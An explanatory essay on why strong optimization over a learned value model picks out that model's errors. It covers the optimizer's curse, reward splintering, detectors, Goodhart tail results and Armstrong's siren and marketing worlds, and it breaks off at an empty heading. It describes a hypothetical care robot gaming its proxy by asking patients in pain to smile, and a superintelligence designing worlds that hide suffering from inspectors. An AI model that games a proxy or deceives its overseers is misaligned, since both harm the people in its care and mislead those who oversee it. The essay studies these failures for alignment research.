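# Why strong optimization reaches situations where a learned value concept fails and detectors do not notice

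## What are a learned value concept, a detector of its failure and a planner?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose what to do with a planner, which searches through many possible plans, predicts where each would lead and scores the predicted outcomes. The system then carries out the plan with the highest score. Engineers can write down what counts as winning a game of chess, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for a goal like a patient's wellbeing, so engineers train a scoring function on examples that people have labelled. This function is a learned value concept, and people have grounds to trust it mainly in situations like those examples. Designers therefore often add a detector, a separate procedure that checks for situations in which the learned concept may no longer apply. Researchers have studied both parts, but how well they work under a strong search is an open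 problem, because the search may find plans that the concept scores too highly and the detector does not flag.

Imagine a care robot in a nursing home. Its engineers film several thousand short scenes, nurses mark each one "well" or "not well", and a neural network learns to predict the mark from the footage. In these scenes, wellbeing and smiling almost always occur together. The network can therefore predict the marks accurately by recognising wellbeing, smiles or some blend of the two, and the training data don't favour any of these.

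This network is the robot's value model: a learned function that scores plans or outcomes and stands in for what people actually value. The true value is what the value model is meant to estimate, here how well the patient really is. Write V̂(a) for the value model's score of a plan a, and V(a) for its true value. The robot has V̂(a) when it chooses. Usually nobody has V(a) at that moment; a nurse may find out the next morning, a doctor a month later. (Where the labels are human judgements and engineers use the value model to train an AI system or to select among its outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, the usual name is reward model.)

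The planner is the procedure that searches for the action a with the highest predicted value, V̂(a). The robot's planner might compare bringing tea, moving a pillow, fetching a doctor and asking the patient to smile. Asking for a smile takes little effort, and a patient in pain will often smile out of politeness, which raises V̂ without changing V. The value model can also score too low. *Reward splintering for AI design*, a post by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, includes the case of people with frozen face muscles, who can be happy but cannot smile. The robot would give them low scores even when they were happy.

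### The detector and its four outcomes

A detector is any procedure that raises an alarm when the value model may not apply. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), detection algorithms typically compute a score for each input and compare it with a preset threshold, and they differ mainly in how they compute the score. The simplest use the classifier's highest class probability as the score, assuming that it is higher for inputs like those in the training data. When the care robot's detector raises an alarm, the robot drops the plan and calls a nurse.

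Detectors also differ in what they check for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of check, using the example of software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. A monitor can check whether the system is still within the operating conditions its engineers specified, whether an input departs from the training data, or whether the model is likely to fail on the input. For the robot, the specified conditions might be adult patients in lit rooms, which a child in the bed would violate. An adult in an oxygen mask would meet those conditions but may look unlike anything in the nurses' scenes.

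Only the last of the three targets is failure itself. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give it an exact form. Let f be the trained model and Ω(x) the correct answer for an input x. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A perfect monitor outputs 0 (accept) for every input x in the model's scope and 1 (reject) for every x outside it. The scope depends on the particular model, so retraining the network also changes the perfect monitor. Requiring an exact match is too strict for a value model, which outputs a number, so "correct" has to mean within a margin that people would accept. In either case, nobody can build the perfect monitor directly, because it would need the correct answers that the model was built to supply. Working detectors instead use a stand-in for incorrectness,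 very often how unfamiliar the input is.

Unfamiliar and wrong are different properties. In one illustration by Guérin and colleagues, an image classifier labels 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness and 37.9% after a severe one. The moderately brightened pictures are arguably outside the training distribution, but a monitor that rejected them all would throw away four correct answers for every wrong one. There are also pictures that closely resemble the training data and that the model still gets wrong. So there are four cases to keep apart:

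| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Value model right | The robot carries out a good plan | False alarm: the robot calls a nurse for nothing |
| Value model wrong | Undetected error: the robot carries out a plan that the value model overrates | Caught error: the robot drops the plan and a nurse steps in |

False alarms reduce availability, the engineering term for a system's readiness to do its job, and missed errors reduce safety. Setting the threshold to make the detector more sensitive moves cases from the left column to the right in both rows, so there are fewer missed errors but more false alarms. A value model is also wrong when it underrates a plan, but the planner tends to pass over such plans, and the result is a missed opportunity. "Undetected error" therefore means only a plan that the value model overrates and the detector does not flag. The problem is how often a planner chooses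 such a plan, and whether searching harder makes it do so more often.

### How a value concept breaks down

A value model can be wrong because of plain noise, as when poor light hides a face. Concept breakdown is a deeper failure, in which a learned value concept no longer gives a correct or well-defined answer in a new situation. Armstrong calls this model splintering. He explained in episode *18* of AXRP (2022), a podcast about alignment research, that it happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. His toy example is close to the care robot. An AI system gets its reward from images in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". The system then gains the ability to change the text. A smiling face can now have "sad" written on it, and the old reward does not determine whether the expression or the text should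 count.

Sometimes an old concept has one clear successor. The meaning of energy changed slightly with relativity, but the continuity is evident. According to Armstrong, temperature has at least two successors: the physicist's quantity, defined through energy and entropy, and the felt experience of hot and cold. Values can be harder still, because there may be no right successor until somebody chooses one. Armstrong asks whether people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, are truly happy. He treats this as a judgement call and is inclined to count them as happy. If a designer decides otherwise, an AI system that maximises happiness may freely sacrifice these people's happiness to other goals. In such cases V(a) itself is unsettled, so a better estimate of it would not help.

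Armstrong's formal version starts from a model with three components: a set of features F, a set of environments E in which the model holds, and a probability distribution Q for inferring some features from others. For the ideal gas law, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, the environments are ordinary temperatures and pressures, and Q is the law that connects the features. A refinement is a richer model that covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. The van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law by adding a feature, the volume that the molecules take up, which distinguishes gases that were identical under the old law. Each old environment now corresponds to one or more new ones.

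Extending the old model's reward R to the richer model requires a new reward that agrees with R on every case the old model covered. Many functions do, so Armstrong considers only natural extensions, roughly those that are simple to state in the new features. The concept has survived the change if the natural extensions agree with each other, and the reward has splintered if they disagree.

He illustrates this with an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory handles "rubes", which are red, smooth, cube-shaped and dark at night, and "bleggs", which are blue, furred, egg-shaped and glow. The reward is the number of rubes. A system that tracks all four features can express this reward by counting red things, smooth things, cubes or dark things, or by any weighted mixture of these counts whose weights add up to one. Every version gives the same total on the factory's ordinary stock.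 But if a furred red cube that is dark at night arrives, versions that give different weights to smoothness give different totals.

| Candidate reward | Ordinary rube | Ordinary blegg | Furred red cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count red things | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count smooth things | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of all four features | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The formula in the bottom row is one of Armstrong's. It penalises redness but still matches the human's labels on every training object. For a smooth blue cube that does not glow, it returns 2, twice the score of a real rube.

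Any reward can be made to splinter if contrived rules are allowed. For example, a rule that counts all red objects except this one furred cube also fits the training data perfectly. Requiring simplicity excludes that rule, but simplicity comes in degrees, as does the disagreement a designer is willing to ignore, so splintering is also a matter of degree. Armstrong said on AXRP that he was not sure his formalism was ideal and that it might be too general. He added that it is general enough to produce toy cases in which extending a concept is easy and others in which it is hopeless.

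For the care robot, the patient who smiles on request is like the furred cube, because "smiling" and "free of pain" both fit the nurses' labels but classify her differently. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI system that earns reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction" and later finds that smiles predict the click almost perfectly. Noticing this new feature does not by itself splinter the reward, since it makes no difference whether the reward follows smiles or clicks as long as they occur together. The reward splinters once the system meets smiling people who leave before they reach the survey, or bored people who click at random. The system's own actions can also break a correlation, and Armstrong would have the system be extra cautious in that case. No one was asking for smiles in the nurses' scenes, so a smile is different evidence about pain once the robot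 can ask for one.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Armstrong proposes using splintering as a detector. If the reward from training has several natural extensions that disagree, the system should conclude that it has left its training distribution. He adds that the test could work for features that neither the human nor the system tracked at first. Suppose the system learns only later that all the training rubes contained palladium and all the training bleggs contained vanadium, while many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. The old reward does not determine how to classify rubes that contain vanadium, and the system can discover this by re-examining the training data with the new feature included.

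The later post turns this into a number. Each candidate reward r receives a weight f(r) = exp(−d(r,R) − c(r)), where d is its distance from the given reward R on the labelled data and c its complexity, so that simple candidates with a good fit weigh most. Let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that the system could reach if it pursued r alone. The measure of splintering is

Σ f(r)·m(r) − m( Σ f(r)·r )

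The left-hand term adds up what each candidate could reach on its own, and the right-hand term is the best that one policy can do for all of them. Take two candidates for the robot, smiles and freedom from pain, with a weight of one half each. Joking all day scores 1 on smiles and 0 on pain, medical treatment scores 0 and 1, and a mixed routine scores 0.6 on both. Each candidate can reach 1 alone, so the left-hand term is 1. The mixed routine is the best compromise, so the right-hand term is 0.6 and the gap is 0.4. If a routine scored 1 on both, the gap would be zero. When the gap exceeds a preset threshold, the system treats its reward as splintered. Armstrong proposes that the system then act conservatively, for instance by giving most weight to the worst-served candidate, or ask people the question that best separates the candidates.

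One reader of Armstrong's first account of the idea objected that leaving the training distribution and refining a model are separate events. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs leaves its training distribution when it is shown a white cat, though its model has not changed. Controlling the environment helps prevent the first kind of event, while designing the learner differently helps prevent the second. Armstrong prefers to treat all such cases as a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a revolution in physics. The same reader noted that machine learning already has many measures of uncertainty and thought them very good at suppressing failures of all kinds, but warned that they would not catch every bad situation. Armstrong answered that detection would be only one part of the process and a matter of degree. He thereby gave up the guarantee that every failure would be detected,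 and he did not say how many situations would be missed or which ones.

Most detectors in use belong to one of two families. Some compute a familiarity score, which measures how closely a situation resembles the training data, and raise an alarm when the score is low. Dario and colleagues list versions based on distance to training examples, on estimated density, and on the reconstruction error of an autoencoder (a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it). Others compare the answers of several models that fit the same data, often an ensemble of networks trained for the same task, and raise an alarm when the answers diverge. Armstrong's measure belongs to this second family.

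### How hard the planner searches

The base distribution is the distribution of plans before any selection for high score. If the robot learned its routines by imitating nurses, its base distribution consists of the things nurses do, in about the proportions in which they do them. Optimization pressure is how far the search moves the choice away from these typical plans. A simple way to apply it is best-of-N, which draws N plans from the base distribution and keeps the one that V̂ scores highest. At N = 1 the value model has no influence and the robot behaves like an average nurse. At N = 10,000 the robot carries out the plan that outscored 9,999 others, and an error in any of the 10,000 scores could have changed which plan that was. Other planners build plans step by step or adjust them to raise the score, so the number of candidates does not always measure their optimization pressure well.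 Researchers then often use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the plans the search selects with the base distribution.

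## Why does picking the best-scoring plan select the value model's errors?

Suppose the care robot's value model is unbiased. It scores some plans too high and others too low, but if engineers trained it many times on fresh scenes, its errors for any one plan would average out to zero. The plan with the highest score will still, on average, be worse than its score. A plan can come out on top because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and engineers can't tell which from the score alone. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, in which analysts estimate what each of a firm's options is worth. A firm that always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

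The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out in two inequalities. Let w be the winner, the plan with the highest score, and g the plan that is truly best. Then

V̂(w) − V(w) ≥ V̂(w) − V(g) ≥ V̂(g) − V(g)

The first inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than g, and the second holds because no plan has a higher score than w. Which plan is g does not depend on the scores, so the right-hand term is the error of an unbiased estimate and averages zero. The left-hand term is the disappointment, the amount by which the chosen plan falls short of its score, so its average is at least zero. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), that average is zero only when the top-scoring plan is certain to be the best one. The proof does not depend on the shape of the errors or the number of plans.

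### How large the disappointment gets

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and expects its estimated value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The figure is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty options. Standard results for the normal distribution show that the average keeps rising as options are added, but more and more slowly, reaching 3.2 for a thousand options, 4.4 for a hundred thousand and 4.9 for a million.

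Options of equal value are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate them. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. Their original figures for this case came from a faulty simulation, and they published a *Correction to* the paper (2007) after a reader noticed. The corrected disappointment is larger and shrinks more slowly:

| Gap Δ between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
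|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When the gap is as large as a typical error, the firm picks the best option almost three-quarters of the time, but its estimate for the chosen option is still too high by about half a standard deviation.

Errors that all options share do less harm. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and an overestimated option wins. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's estimate is right on average. A camera setting that makes every patient look a little happier would raise all of the robot's scores and change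 none of its choices. Errors matter when they favour some plans over others. For example, the link between smiles and wellbeing favours asking for a smile.

### A high estimate is not yet a bad choice

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but the decision itself may be fine. If nothing distinguishes the options beforehand and all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, treats the overestimate of the winner and the regret over a wrong choice as separate problems, and the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about. A hospital that budgets on the robot's predictions needs to know the overestimate, while a patient is affected only by which plan the robot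 carries out.

Picking the highest estimate leads to worse choices when some estimates are much noisier than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled exactly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two throws of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who picks that box gets five fewer coins than the exactly labelled box holds. A planner has the same problem when its value model's concept has broken down for some plans. The model's scores are fairly accurate for plans like those in the training scenes and very noisy for the rest, so the plans with noisy scores are more likely to get the top score.

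### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what was known before scoring. The analyst writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values, and an error model, which gives the probability of each score for a given true value. Bayes' rule then yields the expected true value of each plan in the light of its score, and the planner picks the plan for which this posterior mean is highest. If the true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the errors a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the posterior mean is

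E[V | V̂] = μ + b(V̂ − μ),  with b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The factor b pulls every score towards the mean. It ranges from near 1 for a precise score to near 0 for a very noisy one. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving language model prompts, applies the formula to prompt changes that had been selected. The true effect of a change averaged about 1 percentage point, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between changes, and a typical measurement had an error of about 3 points. This makes b roughly 0.28, so a change that measured +10 points has an expected true effect of about +3.5.

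The correction can also reverse a ranking. With μ = 0 and τ = 1, a plan that scores 3.0 with an error standard deviation of s = 1 has b = 0.5 and a posterior mean of 1.5. A plan that scores 2.5 with s = 0.5 has b = 0.8 and a posterior mean of 2.0, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that a planner that picks the plan with the largest posterior mean has an average disappointment of zero. This is because the posterior mean is the average true value over all cases with the same scores, and the planner uses no information beyond those scores to choose. By the same argument, these choices are, on average, at least as good as choices by raw score.

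Both guarantees hold only if the prior and the error model match the world. If the prior is very wide, b is nearly 1 and the corrected scores are almost the same as the raw ones. Little correction is needed if the true values are that widely spread, because noise would seldom change their order. But if the true values lie close together, the chosen plan will disappoint almost as much as it would without the correction. A prior can also be too narrow. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports that shrinkage towards a fixed mean performs best when the assumed prior is exactly right, and becomes too aggressive when the true effects are larger than the prior allows. Ben-Haim objects to the whole remedy by asking where the probability distributions come from.

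For the care robot, engineers would estimate them by comparing its scores with nurses' marks on scenes held back from training, and might find b = 0.5. Those scenes don't include asking a patient in pain to smile, so the error on that plan adds nothing to the measured s, and the robot halves the plan's score like all the others. Halving every score doesn't change their order, so the robot still carries out the same plan, though the hospital now expects less of it. The choice would change only if the error model assigned this plan a much larger error than the rest, and for that the engineers would need to know in advance that the value concept might fail there.

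### Measurements on systems that rewrite their own instructions

Developers now build language-model systems that improve themselves by proposing a change to their own instructions, testing it on a small set of tasks and keeping it if the score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the optimizer's curse in such loops. In each round, a model from Qwen, a family of openly available language models, saw its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best-scoring version replaced the current one if it did better on the selection set, which held between 16 and 256 test items. Hu and Tang kept a further 600 items out of the loop to estimate how well each instruction really performed.

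The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but most later rewrites made it worse, and only 4 to 39% improved on the version they were meant to replace. In the main study, whose hypotheses Hu and Tang had fixed in writing beforehand, the final instruction's score on a 16-item selection set exceeded its accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions on question classification, where the smallest model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On school mathematics, the real gain did not grow detectably.

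Hu and Tang model the gap as Smith and Winkler do, but add an error that all candidates in a round share. On fresh test items the shared error averages zero, and the best candidate's gain is overstated by (1 − b)·σ·κ. Here σ is the spread of the measured gains apart from the shared error, b is the fraction of the variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate, which is 1.03 for four candidates. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 items, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1, though the prediction was several points off in individual settings. Hu and Tang also show that selection can overstate the effect of a single candidate. If a proposed change is harmful by one standard deviation of the noise, and the loop keeps it only when it appears to help, the accepted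 cases overstate its effect by about 1.5 standard deviations.

Established tools had the same problem. GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, used 16 validation items to measure its improvement on question classification and reported 38.8 points, when the real improvement was 19.2. On bank customers' requests, it reported an improvement of 18.8 points when the real one was 1.2.

The statistical remedies helped less than the theory might suggest. A Bayesian acceptance rule, calibrated on separate pilot runs, finished 2.1 points below the simple keep-if-better rule, and a rule that confirmed each winner on the other half of the test items finished 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically clear when Hu and Tang pooled the settings. An audit that played no part in the selection did help. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average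 bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

In these experiments the errors came mostly from small samples, so adding test items reduced them. The held-out items were the same kind as the selection items, and every answer was either right or wrong. Concept breakdown is harder to fix, because a value model that has learned to count smiles will count them just as confidently on ten thousand more scenes.

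### Errors that more data does not remove

When the errors are random, the usual remedy for the optimizer's curse is an independent second estimate. The planner chooses a plan using the first set of scores, and engineers predict its result from the second. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that this prediction is right on average if the second set is unbiased. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines what happens when the second set is biased.

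Their first example has a single decision, a number t between 0 and 1, such as the dose of a drug. The benefit rises linearly from zero at t = 0 to its maximum at t₀, then falls linearly to zero at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited data on doses chosen at random and fits a straight line through the origin. With t₀ = 0.99, the line is wrong only over the last hundredth of the range, apart from a slight error in its slope. If the maximum benefit is 1, the line's mean squared error is about 0.003, so it would pass any ordinary test of accuracy. But a rising line is highest at its end, so the optimizer picks t = 1, where the model predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves produce the same line.

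Bastani and colleagues then studied a real application, the assignment of refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They simulated data that closely resembled the published setting, but in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignment and to estimate its benefit, gave an estimated employment gain of about 60%, within the published range of 22 to 75%. The simulation proves that the usual method can produce estimates of this size when there is no gain, but it does not prove that the published gains are illusory. One of the research teams has since produced estimates that do not rely on a predictive model. Among 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that learned a decision rule from data and reported its benefit, 53 relied on a predictive model in this way, and 35 of those evaluated the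 rule with the same model that had produced it.

In both examples, the model is accurate on average over the historical data, but the optimizer picks a decision where the model is inaccurate. A value model that agrees with the nurses on 99% of held-back scenes has the same problem as the straight line, because its accuracy applies to typical plans, which the planner does not choose.

### Light and heavy tails

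The damage from harder selection depends on how often very large errors occur. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa analyze a simple case. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the score as the true value plus an error, V̂ = V + X, and assume that V and X are independent. They represent optimization as keeping only outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold t, then ask how the average true value of the remaining outcomes changes as t rises.

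If both V and X follow normal distributions, the expected true value keeps rising with the score. Normal distributions thin out very fast. Of all values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are 5 or more above it. Extreme values of either V or X are so rare that a very high score most probably combines a fairly high true value with a fairly high error. Each extra point of score therefore adds a fixed fraction of a point of expected true value, which is b in the shrinkage formula.

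The tails of heavy-tailed distributions fall more slowly than an exponential curve. Thomas and Kwa's example is a density proportional to exp(−√|x|), where each further step outwards lowers the probability by a smaller proportion than the one before. When V and X both have such tails, a high total usually comes almost entirely from one of them, and if the tails are equally heavy, each is the source half the time. If the error X has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value V, nearly all of a high score is error. Thomas and Kwa prove that if X is subexponential (a condition slightly stricter than heavy-tailed) and its tail is heavier than V's by more than a linear factor, the average true value of the selected outcomes returns to the average of all outcomes as the threshold t grows. Moderate selection therefore raises the true value, but stronger selection loses the gain. If the tail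 of X is lighter than exponential, true value keeps growing with the threshold, whatever the tail of V. If both tails are heavy but V's is much heavier, strong selection ends up increasing true value and not error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the argument to reward models and training with a KL penalty. In the original post, Thomas and Kwa conclude that a normal distribution is a misleading default because its tails are lighter than those of most real quantities.

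Readers of the post objected mainly to the assumption of independence. One pointed out that smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but wouldn't in a world with many more lifelike dummies than humans. This kind of error appears when the situation changes, and does not behave like random noise added to the true value. Thomas and Kwa accept that independence fails in practice, for instance because more complicated plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to judge. They also show that the reassuring result is fragile. Suppose V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary plans, with V between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The estimates are unbiased and all errors are light-tailed. Yet the average true value of the selected plans levels off as the threshold rises, because the highest scores all come from ordinary plans with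 lucky errors. The exact limit is 1, rather than the zero Thomas and Kwa suggest, because ordinary plans with V close to 1 need the smallest errors to pass a high threshold. If the errors had been as large for excellent plans as for ordinary ones, the average true value would have kept rising with the threshold.

Another reader thought "catastrophic" was too strong for a return to the average. Thomas and Kwa replied that selection cannot do worse than the average under independence, and that how bad the average is depends on where the search starts. A robot that learned its routines from nurses would fall back to an average nurse's plan. If a system's unselected behaviour is useless or dangerous, its average plan would be too. Without independence, the selected plan can be worse than a random one.

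### Adding a detector that catches 99%

Suppose the robot now has a good detector. It discards every plan the detector flags and carries out the best-scoring plan that remains. We measure scores in standard deviations of an ordinary plan's score. Half of the variance in ordinary plans' scores comes from real differences between plans and half from ordinary error, so b = 0.5. One plan in 1,000 breaks the value concept. Such a plan scores 6 units too high, and its true value is the same on average as that of other plans. The detector catches 99% of these plans and raises no false alarms.

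One plan in 100,000 is then an undetected error, and the chance that a pool of N plans contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N

| Plans compared (N) | Best ordinary score, on average | Chance of an undetected error in the pool | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1% | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 10% | 1.75 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 63% | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | over 99.99% | 0.75 |

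An undetected error scores about 6 and the best of 100,000 ordinary plans about 4.4, so a single undetected error beats a pool of that size roughly 94% of the time. The detector is equally good in every row of the table, but the robot almost never carries out an undetected error when it compares 1,000 plans and practically always does when it compares a million. A test on typical plans would find one failure in 100,000 and would not show how the risk grows with the number of plans compared.

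Making a detector miss a tenth as many errors only allows ten times as many candidates at the same risk. With a detector that catches 99.9% of the plans that break the concept, one plan in a million is an undetected error, so the chance of having at least one among the candidates reaches 63% at a million candidates instead of 100,000. Keeping that chance at 1% with a million candidates would require a detector that catches 99.999% of such plans. Even without undetected errors, going from 100,000 to a million candidates would raise the true value of the chosen plan by only about a quarter of a unit.

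With the correct error model, the Bayesian remedy would work here. A plan that passes the detector with a score of 4.4 has about a 4% chance of being an undetected error. That chance is 62% at a score of 5 and 99.8% at 6. The expected true value therefore rises to about 2.1 at a score of 4.3 and falls almost to zero at 6, so a Bayesian planner would choose a plan that scores 4 over one that scores 6. But the calculation uses the numbers 6 and one in 100,000, which both describe plans the engineers have no labels for.

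The errors in this example are also light-tailed and independent of true value, so Thomas and Kwa's result implies that harder selection will eventually raise true value again. This happens once the pool contains so many plans with undetected errors that the planner can pick one that also has real merit. The robot would need about 100 million candidates to get back to the true value it obtained with 1,000.

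Several of the assumptions favor the robot. Plans that break the concept may be worse than average, as when the robot asks for a smile from a patient who needs a doctor. The detector may also do worse on the highest-scoring errors than its overall rate of 99% suggests. The outcome also depends on what the robot does after an alarm. If it stopped and called a nurse whenever its top-scoring plan was flagged, it would carry out an undetected error in only about 1% of searches at N = 100,000, but it would call the nurse in nearly all the others. The example's planner draws its candidates at random from the base distribution. A planner that follows the gradient of the score, repeatedly adjusting a plan in the direction that raises the score, may reach a one-in-100,000 plan after far fewer evaluations.

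## Why does a capable planner reach situations that ordinary testing does not?

Best-of-N can only choose among plans that the base distribution produces. Many planners start from one plan and keep changing it in whatever way raises its score. This can produce plans that the base distribution almost never would, so a test on typical plans would not include them.

Suppose the care robot plans a day of 20 steps with 10 options at each step. There are 10^20 possible plans, and a computer scoring a million per second would need about three million years to score them all. Nine of the ten options are ordinary care, such as bringing tea or moving a pillow, and the tenth is asking the patient to smile. Assume the base distribution picks all ten options equally often, and the value model scores a request for a smile slightly higher than any other option. An average plan then contains two such requests.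 The highest-scoring of a million sampled plans usually contains 10 or 11. The highest-scoring plan overall consists of 20 requests, and sampling would produce it about once in 10^20 draws.

A planner that improves its plan one step at a time finds the highest-scoring plan after scoring 181 plans. It scores one starting plan, then goes through the 20 steps in order, tries the nine alternatives at each and keeps whichever scores best. One pass is enough because the score in the example is a sum over steps. When steps affect each other, the planner may need many passes, or it may get stuck on a plan that no single change improves. But it still needs far fewer evaluations than sampling, because it uses each score to choose what to try next. If the actions are continuous, like the forces on a robot's joints, and the score depends on them smoothly, the planner can use the gradient to adjust all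 of them at once.

Suppose the engineers test the value model and the detector on a million sampled plans. The chance that any of them contains 12 or more requests for a smile is about 6%. Even among a billion plans, the most requests in any one plan would typically be 13. The engineers would learn a lot about plans with a few requests but nothing about the plan the robot carries out, which consists entirely of requests.

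### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) describes an extreme case of this problem. In his thought experiment, people have confined a hostile superintelligent AI so that it can only design future worlds and must describe honestly how to bring each one about. People inspect the designs, and whichever world they approve becomes real. The AI would design a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive on inspection but hides terrible suffering. It has room to hide the suffering because a whole future world is vast and much more complex than the inspection criteria, which are all the values, questions, measurements and clever checks that people bring to the task.

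Armstrong then argues that a siren world could be chosen even if no AI set out to design one. Any siren world an AI could design is already one of the possible worlds, so an unrestricted search for the world that best meets the criteria could find it without anyone intending harm. He grants that siren worlds may be rare, and that really good worlds may outnumber them among those that pass inspection. Being happy may well be easier than suffering while pretending to be happy, since the pretence needs machinery of its own.

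Armstrong's other worry is marketing worlds, which a search produces when it maximises how good a world appears to its inspectors. Such a world need not hide anything evil. People in a good world do not put on displays of happiness for inspectors. Armstrong asks readers to compare two superintelligences, one of which looks after independent, happy people without controlling them much, while the other has lifelike puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. The one with the puppets is better placed to score highly on any scale an outside inspector uses. Armstrong doubts that more checks would help. If people apply a summary measure, then an automated check and then a brief inspection, the search will favour worlds that do well on all three.

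The argument assumes that what people specified and what they forgot to specify compete. Armstrong's example in the comments is that if people want apples but measure bananas, the world with the most bananas probably contains no apples. Requests for smiles and care also compete in the robot's day, because it has only 20 steps and every request replaces some care. The average plan includes 18 steps of care, while the top-scoring plan includes none. If requests took no time, a planner could add any number of them without reducing care. One reader doubted that wants generally compete, since a world that does well on one specified want may also do well on related wants.

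Another reader questioned whether a stricter search yields a smaller proportion of acceptable worlds. The highest-scoring world may well not have the highest true value, but that doesn't mean its true value is low. If score and true value are unrelated among worlds that look acceptable, the highest-scoring one is on average as good as a random one of them. If the score is people's best estimate of true value, the highest-scoring world is still their best choice.

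Armstrong replied that the size of the search matters, not the proportion of such worlds. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A search through 10^101 random worlds will almost certainly include an acceptable one and almost certainly no siren or marketing world. A much larger search will include both, and the siren or marketing world will score highest. The rare undetected errors in the example of the 99% detector were selected in the same way. This explains why a large search selects rare high scorers, but to show that a marketing world is bad, Armstrong still needs the competition between wants.

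A third reader suggested how such competition might arise. Among ordinary worlds, seeming good and being good are correlated. Once a world is very good, real improvements become harder to find, while exploiting a bias in human judgement stays about as easy. The correlation may therefore turn negative among worlds that all seem excellent. The reader added that the best-seeming world could still be very good.

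El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish the two possibilities formally. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which version holds depends on the tail distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. The objecting reader's case, in which score and value are unrelated, is of the weak kind, whereas Armstrong expects the strong kind.

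One commenter proposed calling all of this overfitting. Armstrong thought the ideas were close but not the same, because an overfitted model has fitted random noise. In his examples, the search wrongly targets people's approval instead of a good world, and it may hit that target very accurately.

### Extremal Goodhart

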